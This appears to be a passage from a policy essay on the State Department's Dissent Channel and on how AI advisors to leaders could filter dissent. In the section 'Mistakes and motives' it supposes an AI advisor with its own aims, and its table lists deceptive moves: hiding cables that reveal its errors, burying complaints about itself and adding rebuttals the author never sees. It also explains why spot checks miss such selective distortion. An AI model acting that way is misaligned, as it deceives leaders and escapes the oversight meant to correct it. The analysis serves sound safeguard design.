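Much of the 1977 peak came from Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Melbourne, who sent as many as a dozen messages that year, according to Bird. Without his messages, the total would still be more than 20, well above the five that Bird reports for 1983.

The totals also include messages that had little to do with foreign policy. About 50 of the first 200 were on general subjects such as housing allowances.

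### Two views of what the channel does

Berndt and Holzer write that dissent messages do have an impact. Messages often feed into a discussion already under way or prompt a review, they say, and officials have adapted policies or shifted timetables as a result. They think a dissent can fail at the time and still influence how leaders approach the same problem years later. They say recent messages have led to new policies, but they give no examples because those messages are still classified. As the channel's former overseer, Holzer has seen cases that outsiders haven't, but she also has an interest in its reputation.

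Gurman, the historian, takes almost the opposite view. She argues in The Foreign Service Journal that the channel has had little effect on foreign policy because it has succeeded at "quelling internal dissent in a way that the public could actually support". In her account, the Nixon administration and its successors used the channel for public relations, to look open to disagreement while keeping it out of the newspapers. In a passage that The Foreign Service Journal (2013) quotes, she compares the channel to a "steam valve", since dissenters can vent their disagreement as long as it stays inside the department.

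Her reading of the Cyprus dispute is part of the same argument. When Kissinger offered Congress a blend of several officers' writings in place of Thomas Boyatt's memo, he treated their words as belonging to the institution rather than to individual authors. Otis Pike, the committee chairman, complained that nobody could tell whether a criticism came "from the doorman or the ambassador" (The Foreign Service Journal (2011)).

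Good evidence supports the public relations part. Rogers privately called the East Pakistan cable "miserable", but Kopp recounts that he presided later that year when the diplomats' association gave Archer Blood its award for dissent. Blood thought Rogers was a little embarrassed.

The founders' intentions are harder to establish. William Macomber, who led the reforms, said publicly that the department wanted to get dissent to "people in positions of authority who can do something about it" (The Foreign Service Journal). He also said, "we want to keep it in the house" (The Nation). Gurman treats the first statement as misleading, but Macomber could have meant both, since a manager who wants fewer leaks has a reason to offer people a route that works. The historian Seth Offenbach, who reviewed Gurman's longer academic article in 2011, found her argument convincing on the whole but noted that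 she cited no primary sources from Nixon's presidential archives and did not fully explain Nixon's part in creating the channel.

If the channel was meant to keep dissent inside the department, the results have been mixed. The Syria, travel ban and USAID messages all reached the press before they were submitted or within days afterward. Ann Wright and John Brady Kiesling both sent messages against the Iraq war and then resigned publicly, according to the Congressional Research Service, so writing to the Secretary did not satisfy them.

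Kopp finds only three resignations directly related to Iraq, whereas 266 officers left in 1968 alone. The channel may have kept some people quiet, but Kopp's explanation seems stronger. The country had no mass protest movement over Iraq comparable to the one over Vietnam, and diplomats who objected had less company.

Boyatt, who used the channel, defends it on grounds that overlap with Gurman's criticism. He told Gurman that it "helps to defuse the inevitable tensions policy disagreements generate" (The Nation). In The Foreign Service Journal's *What If I Disagree?* (2011), he argues that dissent within a bureaucracy is effective only if it is institutionalized. Someone who expects to lose most arguments may reasonably value a procedure that lets him make them and keep his job.

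### Messages that moved something

Most of the well-known cases became known because someone leaked them, so they are a poor sample of dissent messages. People leak a dissent when the subject is already controversial, and often when they have given up on persuading the leader in private, so leaked messages probably fail more often than those that stay private.

Bird offers a partial correction, because he learned about more than 20 messages from dozens of interviews in 1984. A few of them had an effect:

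- An officer in Panama warned that the Pan-American Highway was so dangerous that the government should post signs for American travelers. The signs went up.
- An officer in Geneva objected to a rule that American delegations must vote against all new spending by United Nations bodies. Taken literally, it would have obliged them to oppose a study of human rights in Soviet-occupied Afghanistan. The dispute went twice to the department's second- and third-ranking officials, who kept the rule but let the ambassador to the United Nations make exceptions.
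- Junior officers in New York opposed seating the Khmer Rouge as Cambodia's representatives at the United Nations. Donald McHenry, who later became ambassador there, disagreed with them but thought the argument deserved a serious debate and helped to redraft it. The message changed Secretary Cyrus Vance's mind, until the bureau responsible for the region changed it back.

The requests in Panama and Geneva were narrow, and officials could grant them without admitting that a whole policy was wrong. The dissenters in Geneva and New York each had a senior official who wanted their argument heard; in Geneva it was Elliott Abrams, the assistant secretary for humanitarian affairs. The New York message got further than any in the table above, but the Secretary then heard from the people whose policy it criticized, and they had better access to him.

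Van Schooten and Schwellenbach (2020), in *Stifling Dissent*, a study for the watchdog group POGO, found two more cases of partial influence. In 2017 Elzar Camper, a security specialist, proposed a larger role for the department's security bureau in vetting visa applicants. The department's leaders thanked him without engaging with his main points, but the bureau's leaders liked the proposal and used parts of it as talking points with National Security Council officials. Joseph Cassidy, who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion, remembers hearing that his message had come up at a National Security Council meeting. Both arguments reached White House staff, although the rules provide no route to them past the Secretary.

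Other messages arrived at the wrong time. An officer at a consulate in Poland predicted that the government would soon impose martial law. It did so before the department had answered, and he never got a reply.

There could be many larger successes in files that nobody outside the department has seen, but the older files make this less likely. After a lawsuit by the National Security Archive, a research group, the department released dozens of early messages with the replies, and it did not choose them because they had leaked. History News Network's *Department of State's Dissent Channel Revealed* describes dissents on Burundi, Nicaragua and Guatemala. It also describes a 1974 dissent from Honduras, which complained that members of Congress were smuggling gemstones in the diplomatic pouch and using embassy staff to find them female companions. The department replied that its current guidance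 on congressional travel was "adequate". If one of these early messages had reversed a major policy, the channel's defenders would have had every reason to mention it by now.

The replies don't settle the matter, because an official can write a dull defense of the policy and still pass the argument to a colleague who uses it. A proper test would compare each old message with what the department did afterwards. The National Security Archive's *2021 Documents in Review* (2021) explains that since 2016 agencies have been unable to withhold documents as "predecisional" once they are 25 years old. That rule now covers every message up to the fall of 2001, although the department can still withhold some for other reasons. For recent messages, the department can keep secret even whether it replied. The Archive requested the reply to a January 2021 dissent that had called on the department to denounce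 the attack on the Capitol, but ten months after the attack the department had not disclosed whether one existed.

On present evidence, Gurman is right about the large policies that Presidents care about. Berndt and Holzer are probably right that some messages improve smaller decisions or start a useful discussion. Kopp's estimate that only "a handful" of messages have affected policy may be a little low if changes to road signs and voting instructions count as policy.

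### Why officers don't write

All of these messages had an author willing to sign, but in 1984 many officers told Bird that they were afraid to use the channel. Kashkett, an officer of the diplomats' association, blamed fear of retaliation for the small number of messages in 2005. A decade later Amelia Shaw, a junior officer in Mexico, asked earlier winners of the association's dissent awards for advice. One told her he had spent many nights staring at his screen before he pressed send. In her place, he said, "I probably wouldn't do it" (The Foreign Service Journal (2015)). The association's 2026 survey suggests that such worries persist.

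Purcell, the labor officer in Melbourne, concluded in 1976 that Communists did not control Australia's trade unions. His colleagues disagreed. The ambassador held Purcell's annual report for more than a month, then forwarded it with a note calling it "tendentious", and the embassy wrote its own report. When Purcell used the Dissent Channel, he received the lowest rating of his career, and the next ambassador asked Washington to transfer him. He took early retirement at the end of 1977.

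The Foreign Service Grievance Board found in 1978 that the embassy had penalized him for using the channel, and it struck the bad ratings from his file. The ambassadors had the most power to punish a dissenter, but the Board declined to reprimand either of them because neither was a career officer and so neither had a performance file to put a reprimand in.

Allen Harris, who reported on human rights in Argentina at about the same time, also received very poor ratings and had still not been promoted by 1984. In 1994 two officers in Dublin dissented when their ambassador, Jean Kennedy Smith, supported a visa for the leader of Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Irish Republican Army. The department's Inspector General upheld their complaints that she had retaliated against them. Secretary Christopher formally reprimanded her, and she kept her post.

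Nobody can say how common retaliation against people who use the Dissent Channel is. The Inspector General told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that the office doesn't track whether retaliation complaints involve the channel. The office had not substantiated the two most recent formal claims, from 2014 and 2015. Bethany Milton, the main drafter of the travel ban message, said she never felt any retaliation but knew one person who she believed had suffered it and had quietly retired.

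Gurman, a critic of the channel, writes in The Nation that the department dismissed "remarkably few" of its users and promoted many to senior positions. Boyatt lost the Cyprus desk within days of his memo but later became an ambassador. Howard Schaffer, one of the officials in Washington who wrote in support of the East Pakistan cable, became ambassador to Bangladesh in 1984.

These careers are reassuring, but even a low rate of reprisal may discourage people. The Foreign Service dismisses officers who are not promoted within a set time, and assignments depend heavily on reputation, so a mild penalty at the wrong moment can end a career. Cassidy advised a colleague not to use the channel unless the matter was "the issue of her career".

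Officers may use the channel less because they can disagree in other ways, as well as out of fear. Alfred Atherton, who ran the Foreign Service's personnel system in 1984, told Bird that the decline might represent "the success of the system", because officers were getting their views into ordinary policy papers. Berndt and Holzer also say that most dissent happens in meetings, memos and routine cables, as it should. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, who are far more critical of the channel, concede that people need it less when leaders welcome disagreement.

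Shaw's experience gives Atherton some support. She thought the rules on how unwed mothers living abroad pass on American citizenship were unfair. Two sympathetic managers backed her, so she argued against the rules in a regular cable and did not need the channel. The approvals took six months, and the department kept its position.

Atherton's explanation of the 1980s, though, does not fit the Carter years well. If receptive leaders make the channel unnecessary, use should have been low under Carter, whose administration encouraged dissent, according to everyone Bird spoke to. Instead, use was the highest ever, even allowing for Purcell, and it fell when officers thought the leadership had become less receptive. The number of messages therefore seems to depend on how safe and worthwhile people think it is to write one. Shaw also mentions apathy and asks how many dissent papers have ever accomplished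 anything. An officer who expects nothing to change has little reason to take even a small risk.

### Where most corrections are lost

A simple calculation helps to compare the obstacles. The figures are invented, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that a government department makes 1,000 errors of policy. Its staff notice half of them and report 30 percent of those they notice. The department delivers 90 percent of the reports, the leader reads 80 percent of those delivered, and he acts on 20 percent of those he reads. The share of errors he corrects is the product of the five:

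0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0216

So he corrects about 22 errors, or 2 percent. Staff miss 500 and notice another 350 but don't report them, so the channel could help with at most 150.

| Change in the assumptions | Errors corrected out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Every report is delivered | 24 |
| The leader reads every report delivered | 27 |
| Staff report 60 percent of what they notice | 43 |
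| The leader acts on 40 percent of what he reads | 43 |
| Both reporting and action double | 86 |
| Delivery falls to 20 percent | 5 |

Because the rates at each stage multiply, doubling any one of them would double the total. But delivery is already at 90 percent, so perfect delivery would raise the total by only a ninth. Perfect reporting would more than triple it, and perfect action would multiply it by five. The Dissent Channel's most detailed rules, on transmission, distribution and deadlines, cover delivery, which on these figures has the least room for improvement.

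The last row shows why those rules still matter. If superiors could stop most dissents, as the embassy in Saigon stopped the finding about the Cai Lay school, the department would lose more than three-quarters of its corrections. Delivery is high in the example because the channel already exists.

The assumption that the Secretary reads dissent messages is also open to doubt. Blinken said he read every message, but in 1984 a working group within the Open Forum charged that the Secretary never saw any. If that was true, the channel would have had almost no effect in that period unless another senior official could act on a message.

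The calculation also wrongly treats the stages as independent. If fear falls and more people write, the additional messages may be weaker or less important than those from people who felt strongly enough to take the risk. If reporting doubles but the leader then acts on only 15 percent of what he reads, he corrects 32 errors, and about half of the expected gain is lost. He also should not aim to act on everything, because some dissenters are wrong and the example counts only those who are right.

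A reply corrects nothing by itself, so it is not a separate step here, but it may affect whether the next officer writes. Boyatt waited four months for a response to his Cyprus memo, and Bird describes that response as a mere acknowledgement. Cassidy doesn't recall a formal reply. Long afterwards, someone on the Policy Planning Staff told him informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". If he had heard that at the time, with reasons, he would have had something better to tell the colleague who later asked him whether to write a dissent memo.

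## What changes when the filter is an AI advisor

In the cases so far, only people softened, delayed or withheld advice. Software could now do some of this, because leaders have begun to ask chatbots about policy and the State Department has given one to most of its staff. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible answers. A dominant AI advisor would be an AI system that a leader relies on so heavily that most information and advice passes through it. No public evidence shows that any leader relies on one AI system that much.

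### What leaders do with chatbots now

The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper in August 2025 that he often used AI tools for "a second opinion". He asked what others had done and whether his government should "think the complete opposite" (Thanh Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). The remark caused a public debate in Sweden (Min, 2025, *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*), although inviting the opposite view is close to the Dissent Channel's purpose.

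British ministers have differed in their use of chatbots. Peter Kyle, a former technology secretary, used ChatGPT for policy advice and asked it which podcasts he should appear on. His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, have not used chatbots for ministerial business, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026).

In October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, publicly defended a decision with an answer from Google's Gemini. He had the heads of two investigative and prosecuting agencies attend cabinet meetings, and critics objected because the agencies might one day investigate him. The answer, which he posted under the heading "I asked Gemini", supported him on the ground that the law places both agencies under the president. Opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini and got answers that supported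 them, as The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026) recounts. Lee's office said he had only checked legal facts. But before taking office he had said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

Donald Trump has confirmed that he uses AI. When reporters asked how, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that" (The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026)). Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026) relays a Time magazine report that he spent hours in the White House questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company. According to Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro, Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat*, a Romanian account of the same report, Trump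 and Musk met privately in December 2025, about a month before American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump reportedly asked Grok how Venezuelans would react to a capture, and its answer was that Maduro was deeply unpopular and many would celebrate.

The story relies on one person who was at the meeting, and it doesn't indicate that Grok recommended the operation. It still led two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, to ask the White House to preserve its staff's chatbot prompts and the answers. The White House replied that it keeps all the records the law requires, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Трамп может советоваться с ИИ по важным политическим решениям*, which cites Politico.

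All these leaders also have ministers, aides and intelligence agencies, so on present evidence none of them fits the definition of a leader with a dominant AI advisor. However, the public learned of the Grok session about ten months after it happened, and a leader who came to depend on a chatbot might not announce it.

### StateChat

AI could also come to filter information at an earlier stage, in the reports officials use to write their advice. The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, uses technology from Palantir and Microsoft. By June 2025 it had about 40,000 users, and the department was using it to transcribe notes, draft emails and analyze cables (Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *US State Department cable says agency using AI*). FedScoop reported that the department was also working to let StateChat query cables and to put it on diplomats' government phones.

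The federal Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), which invested $18.2 million in the department's AI tools, says the chatbot now reaches 62,000 of the department's 80,000 employees. TMF's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* also claims that users save an average of two hours a week. The fund is describing its own investment, so the claimed savings deserve some caution, but the need is easy to believe because staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, more than anyone could read. TMF's *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI* says the purpose is to let staff "rapidly filter insights" from the department's data.

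The department has also used StateChat in personnel work. In June 2025 it announced that the tool would pick the Foreign Service officers who sit on the annual selection boards, which decide promotions (Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025)). It had just postponed that year's boards and dismissed the members it had already chosen, over AFSA's objections. A spokesperson said the evaluations themselves "will not be done by AI". Dissenters' careers depend on these boards, so whoever writes the software's selection criteria has some influence over who judges dissenters, though picking a panel is a limited task that random selection might do as well.

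There is no public evidence that the department uses StateChat to sort, summarize or answer dissent messages.

### Where an AI could sit on the route

The economic officer in the earlier example believes that new sanctions will strengthen the government they target. Suppose she, her ambassador and the Secretary all use such a tool.

An officer writing a dissent about sanctions would first want to know what other embassies have reported. If she asks an AI advisor for a summary, she can't notice a cable it left out, whereas with a list of search results she could at least see how much she hadn't read. Her questions may also leave a record on the department's system. Officers who already fear monitoring might avoid researching a dissent there, and so write a weaker one.

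**Drafting.** She might then ask the chatbot to improve her draft. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes experiments in which language models improved short posts people had written on contested subjects. One test compared the opinions in 400 posts about feminism with those in the improved versions. A small Google model, gemma-3-12b-it, shifted the average opinion on every topic tested, making it more favorable on all of them except atheism. The models expressed a positive view of atheism but still tended to push posts against it, so the operators could not have predicted the direction by asking a model for its opinion.

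The shift also depended on the text that came before the request. A bias in favor of abortion weakened, and even reversed, as that text became more conservative. This is the most relevant finding for a government chatbot, because its operators can add standing instructions that users don't see. However, the finding comes from social media posts rather than policy memos, and an officer who knows her subject would probably catch a large change before signing.

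The State Department needs software to sort its ordinary cables, but not the nine or so Dissent Channel messages it receives a year. That might change if chatbots made dissents much easier to write. Carrie Muntean, the retired officer who circulated a paper on leadership, proposed AI-based triage for employees' inquiries, according to The Foreign Service Journal.

British officials have used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The government says the sorting took about two hours and £240, followed by 22 hours of expert checks (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). That is about a second and a half of checking per response, so the experts can't have read them all. Grouping responses into themes is a good way to find out what many people think, but a much worse way to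 find the one person who knows something nobody else does, who may be the most valuable dissenter.

The Secretary might read only a one-paragraph summary of the officer's message. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a fictional scenario in which an AI platform condenses hours or days of interagency analysis for Rubio as he flies to Berlin, and a crisis over a Philippine ship ends before he lands. The paper predicts that AI will remain a tool in diplomats' hands in the short term. But offices would have used the hours saved in the scenario to object to each other's drafts.

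Even a careful summary can leave something out, as Michael McCaul complained about the one-page version of the Kabul message. A leader can also get the summary he wants by how he asks for it. Lee's opponents accused him of this, and one of them, Park Soo-young, said Gemini was well known for giving agreeable answers to people who press it (Segye Ilbo's *이준석 “대통령을 제미나이로 바꾸면 되지 않나”*). The Korean exchange doesn't prove the charge, because the two sides asked different questions and both answers could be true. But it suggests that a Secretary who asks "What is wrong with this dissent?" will learn less than one who asks what would follow if it were right.

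A chatbot could draft a response to all of the officer's arguments in minutes, when she might otherwise wait three months. That would be an improvement if a person also read her message. But a detailed reply is now some evidence that an official has studied the arguments, and it would no longer be if chatbots drafted the replies. Staff do send out machine text without checking it closely. The office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna accidentally left text from the chatbot Claude in the summary of an amendment to a defense bill, The Korea Times reports.

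### Do language models prefer machine-written text?

An officer who avoids the chatbot might face another disadvantage if software ranks her message or weighs it against a bureau's polished defense of the policy. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favor things that other models have described. They paired human and model descriptions of each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, chose between the two, with each pair shown in both orders.

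The clearest result was for products, where every model chose the version with GPT-4's description 77 to 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose it 36 percent of the time, according to a re-analysis in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026). The human descriptions weren't careless, since online sellers often hire professionals to write them, as *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) points out.

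For scientific abstracts, the models chose machine-written text only about 61 percent of the time, and this preference may not have been a bias. In *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, research assistants also preferred GPT-4's abstracts to human ones 60 percent of the time. A policy memo is probably more like an abstract than an advertisement, so the product result is a poor guide to the size of any effect on dissent.

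Żatuchin also checked whether models had an extra preference for text from their own model. It averaged 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may well be zero. The models seem to prefer machine-written prose in general, so a second model from another company might repeat the first one's mistake. In the 27 test runs that recorded the effect of option order, order alone decided a median of 40 percent of the items. An official who asks a model to compare a dissent with the current policy could get a different answer by pasting them in the opposite order.

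These models are old by late-2026 standards, and none of the tests involved advice to a government. It is unclear whether current systems have the same preference, but researchers could easily test this with declassified dissent messages and the department's replies.

### When the leader talks it over

A human aide who dislikes a dissent can argue against it for as long as the leader will listen. An AI may be more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, some of whom took part more than once. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved people on average, compared with a chat about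 an unrelated topic, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

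The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, and they could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, AI also raised more money for a charity than canvassers from a firm that used to collect for it. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and they gave 14.7 pence more on average after talking to the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far participants' views moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were also bad at noticing inaccurate claims. Their sense that the other side had made things up had almost no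 correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were false.

A dissent message is at a disadvantage in an argument with a dominant AI advisor, which could offer the leader dozens of counterarguments and reply to every follow-up. The message from Kabul was four pages long, and its signers couldn't answer objections that Blinken heard after he read it.

A Secretary of State is not much like the participants, who were online volunteers talking to strangers. He has firmer opinions and other people to ask. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, which an advisor's operators need not do. In September 2026, usually ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less if a leader consults the same system every day, since it can repeat the argument, or if he decides the same afternoon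 he consults it.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether leaders follow an AI's advice or a subordinate's formal dissent when the two conflict. Older research on computer forecasts has mixed results. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than a person. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that laypeople gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, while experienced forecasters gave it less. A leader might therefore rely on an AI most in the subjects he knows least about, where he also most needs his diplomats.

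### Mistakes and motives

Most of the problems described so far are unintended errors from which the system has nothing to gain. If a summary omits a warning by mistake, the author can point to the original, and the next mistake will probably be about something else.

The people who control a system could also deliberately bias its advice. Musk was in the room when Trump questioned his company's chatbot, although nobody has produced evidence that he influenced the answers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the builders of persuasive AI could decide which positions their models will and won't argue for. Governments know this problem from human advisers with outside interests, but it is harder to spot when the interested party wrote the model's instructions and isn't at the meeting.

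Training might also leave an AI advisor pursuing aims that neither its users nor its makers chose. It could then pass on harsh criticism of sanctions or air strikes and interfere only with the few messages that threatened its position, such as evidence that its advice was unreliable.

| Point on the route | What an honest error might do | What an advisor with its own aims might do |
|---|---|---|
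| Evidence | Miss a relevant cable | Leave out cables that reveal its own mistakes |
| Drafting | Blunt the wording | Weaken the argument most likely to persuade this leader |
| Sorting | Rank a plainly written memo too low | Class complaints about the advisor as technical matters, outside the channel |
| Summary | Lose the sense of urgency | Report the dissent fairly, then add a rebuttal the author never sees |
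| Reply | Answer the wrong point | Persuade the author that writing again is useless |

None of the reports about Lee, Kristersson or Trump suggests that a chatbot has behaved like this. The difference still matters, because spot checks catch random errors far more easily than selective ones. Suppose an AI summarizes 1,000 messages and staff compare a random 100 of them with the originals. If it has made errors in 50 summaries, staff can expect to find about five. If it has distorted only two, they have a 19 percent chance of finding at least one. Such an advisor could have an excellent record on ordinary dissent and still be unsafe to rely on for the most important messages.

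### Rivals, time and successors

Human gatekeepers also have their own motives, but they work under limits. Kissinger could keep the Dhaka cable from Nixon for a couple of days, but he couldn't stop Rogers from ordering a policy review or be sure the cable wouldn't leak. He had limited time to read what others sent up, and he left office in January 1977.

An AI can serve the Secretary, his critics and 60,000 other employees at the same time. If they all use one system, a rival office's memo no longer provides an independent view, because the same software may have selected its evidence and polished its prose. This could happen without any leader choosing a dominant AI advisor, since a dozen people advising the Secretary might all have asked the same chatbot.

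AI systems do get replaced, and it can happen very quickly. According to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*, a summary on a news aggregator, the department removed Anthropic's Claude from StateChat after the President ordered agencies to cancel the company's contracts. The switch to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 moved the end date of the chatbot's data from June 2025 back to May 2024. Unless someone gave it newer documents, the chatbot would have had no information about Assad's fall or the government's dismantling of USAID. A President who can replace an AI overnight depends on it less than on an entrenched aide. But this change had nothing to do with the quality of the chatbot's advice.

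### Could an AI pass on more bad news than officials do?

There is a good argument that an AI advisor could give leaders less filtered advice. An AI has no promotion to lose, so it lacks one of the main reasons officials keep quiet. It can also process every cable, including the ones that busy desk officers don't read. Software with access to the original report on the Cai Lay school could have shown it alongside the Saigon embassy's edited version to anyone in Washington who asked.

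Even so, an AI that is more candid than any single official might be a worse source than several of them together. Suppose that each of three officials passes on half of all unwelcome reports, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them tells the leader is

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875

Together, the three advisers pass on 87.5 percent of the bad news. If the official replaces them with one AI that passes on 80 percent, he hears less, even though the AI is far more forthcoming than any one of the three.

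The conclusion depends on whether the officials are independent, and often they aren't. If all three are too frightened to mention the same 40 percent of subjects, the leader hears at most 0.6 × 0.875, or 52.5 percent, and the AI is much better. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the argument for the AI is strongest in a government where everyone is afraid of the same thing. Even there, the leader would do better to keep the officials and add the AI than to rely on the AI alone.

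An AI advisor's candor isn't guaranteed either. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. A chatbot could therefore withhold disagreement much as a cautious official does, though not out of fear. Kristersson's habit of asking for the opposite view is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the leader wanting to hear that view.

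A chatbot also mostly answers the questions people ask it. Trump reportedly asked Grok how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture, and the answer was accurate enough to impress him, since many did celebrate. It isn't clear from the published account whether he asked who would govern afterward, or whether Grok raised the subject. A dissent message, by contrast, reaches a leader who hasn't asked for it. To replace the Dissent Channel, an AI would need standing instructions to volunteer bad news, and the leader would have to keep those instructions in place after receiving unwelcome news.

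## Ways to build a bypass around an AI advisor

A bypass channel around a dominant AI advisor has to carry a person's message to the leader without letting the advisor select, rewrite or answer it. Most of the Dissent Channel's rules would still be useful, but they were written to deal with superiors who might stop a message. The Policy Planning Staff must deliver each message, for example, but nothing in the 1998 rules prevents the Secretary from reading a chatbot's summary instead.

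### Six design rules

A human on the Policy Planning Staff should receive each message on paper, or through a mailbox that the advisor can't search, and confirm its arrival. This would take little work at the channel's usual nine or so messages a year. But that person can also reject a message, and a complaint that the advisor is unreliable could easily look like a management matter, which the channel excludes. The rules should therefore state that dissent about the advisor qualifies, and let dissenters appeal a rejection.

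The leader should get the author's own text. Nine messages a year, each as long as the four-page one from Kabul, would total only 36 pages, so lack of time is a poor reason for a Secretary to rely on a summary. A five-page limit, with the evidence in an annex, would help keep the reading short. The author should also get a copy of what the leader received. Thomas Boyatt could object to the blended version of his Cyprus memo because he knew what was in it. This rule protects against distortion but not against indifference. Rogers knew what the Dhaka diplomats had written and disliked it.

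A named official should sign the reply and be willing to discuss it. When Brian Hook answered the dissent on child soldiers in 2017, the dissenters learned who had considered their argument, which facts he accepted and where he disagreed. A signature will prove less once officials can sign a chatbot's draft without reading the dissent, but a conversation is much harder to fake. John Kerry spent about half an hour with some of the signers of the Syria dissent, and nine such meetings a year would take less than one working day.

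The reply is worth little if its writer formed an opinion by asking the same advisor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panels are a good model of independence from the original decision, but a department whose staff all use one chatbot needs a stricter test. Reviewers should work from original documents and write down a provisional view before they consult any AI. This kind of review works best for factual claims, such as whether earlier sanctions had strengthened the governments they targeted. It could not have settled how much risk of a clash with Russia Obama should accept.

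The deadline should depend on the decision. Dissenters would state when the choice becomes hard to reverse, and someone would have to tell the decision-maker about the dissent before then, even without a full reply. The Kabul signers, who wanted flights within 13 working days, would have been entitled to a response by the end of July. Some dissenters will exaggerate the urgency, and others, like the officer in Poland who foresaw martial law, can't know the date. A fast answer can also be poor. The department replied to the Dhaka cable within a day but hardly addressed its main charge.

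The most expensive rule is to keep sources of information independent of the AI. An officer can't contradict the AI about a country if everything she knows about that country came from the AI. The department would need people at its posts who talk to local officials and businesses, ordinary search tools for the original cables, and some analysts who write their assessments before seeing the AI's. After the Columbia accident, investigators wanted every shuttle routinely photographed in orbit. Routine embassy reporting, like routine photographs, would collect evidence of a problem before anyone had to suspect one. The department's recent staff cuts have made this rule harder to follow.

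### What one dissent should tell a leader

Suppose a leader thinks his AI advisor is wrong in 5 percent of major decisions. He expects a dissent in 30 percent of the cases where it is wrong and in 3 percent of those where it is right. (These figures are invented.) In 1,000 decisions the advisor makes 50 errors, and staff dissent from 15 of them. They also dissent from 28.5 of the 950 sound decisions, on average. When a dissent arrives, the chance that the advisor is wrong is therefore

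15 / (15 + 28.5) = 0.345

or about 34 percent.

The dissenter is still more likely to be wrong than right, so the leader shouldn't simply reverse the decision. But a one-in-three chance of a serious mistake justifies a few days of checking, if waiting is safe. The leader learns much less when nobody dissents, because staff miss most errors or don't report them. The chance of error then falls only from 5 percent to 3.7 percent.

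Chatbots could change these figures by making a persuasive dissent very easy to write. If staff dissent from 15 percent of sound decisions, and still from only 30 percent of the errors, the leader receives more than three times as many messages, and the chance that the advisor is wrong in any one of these cases is now only about 10 percent. The 15 useful warnings are hard to find among more than 140 mistaken ones, even though nobody has suppressed them.

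| Assumption | Dissents per 1,000 decisions | Errors they identify | Chance of error, given a dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 44 | 15 | 34% |
| Staff dissent from 15 percent of sound decisions | 158 | 15 | 10% |
| The same flood, but staff also catch twice as many errors | 173 | 30 | 17% |
| The same flood as in the second row, after a check that passes 80 percent of correct dissents and 20 percent of mistaken ones | 41 | 12 | 30% |
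| Original figures, but the advisor errs in only 1 percent of decisions | 33 | 3 | 9% |

Making messages easier to write may also encourage busy or nervous officers to report errors they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The leader could then catch more mistakes, though he would have to read more to find them. A fairly crude check restores most of the value of each message but loses three good ones. Software could do the checking with little effort, but the AI advisor might then be sorting the messages that criticize it.

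There is little evidence yet on how much chatbots increase the volume of complaints. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, received nearly 3,500 in 2025, up 54 percent. Her office said chatbots were directing more people to it, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. That doesn't mean chatbots wrote the complaints. The office has about 75 staff and opened only 19 percent more inquiries, so a smaller share of complaints led to one.

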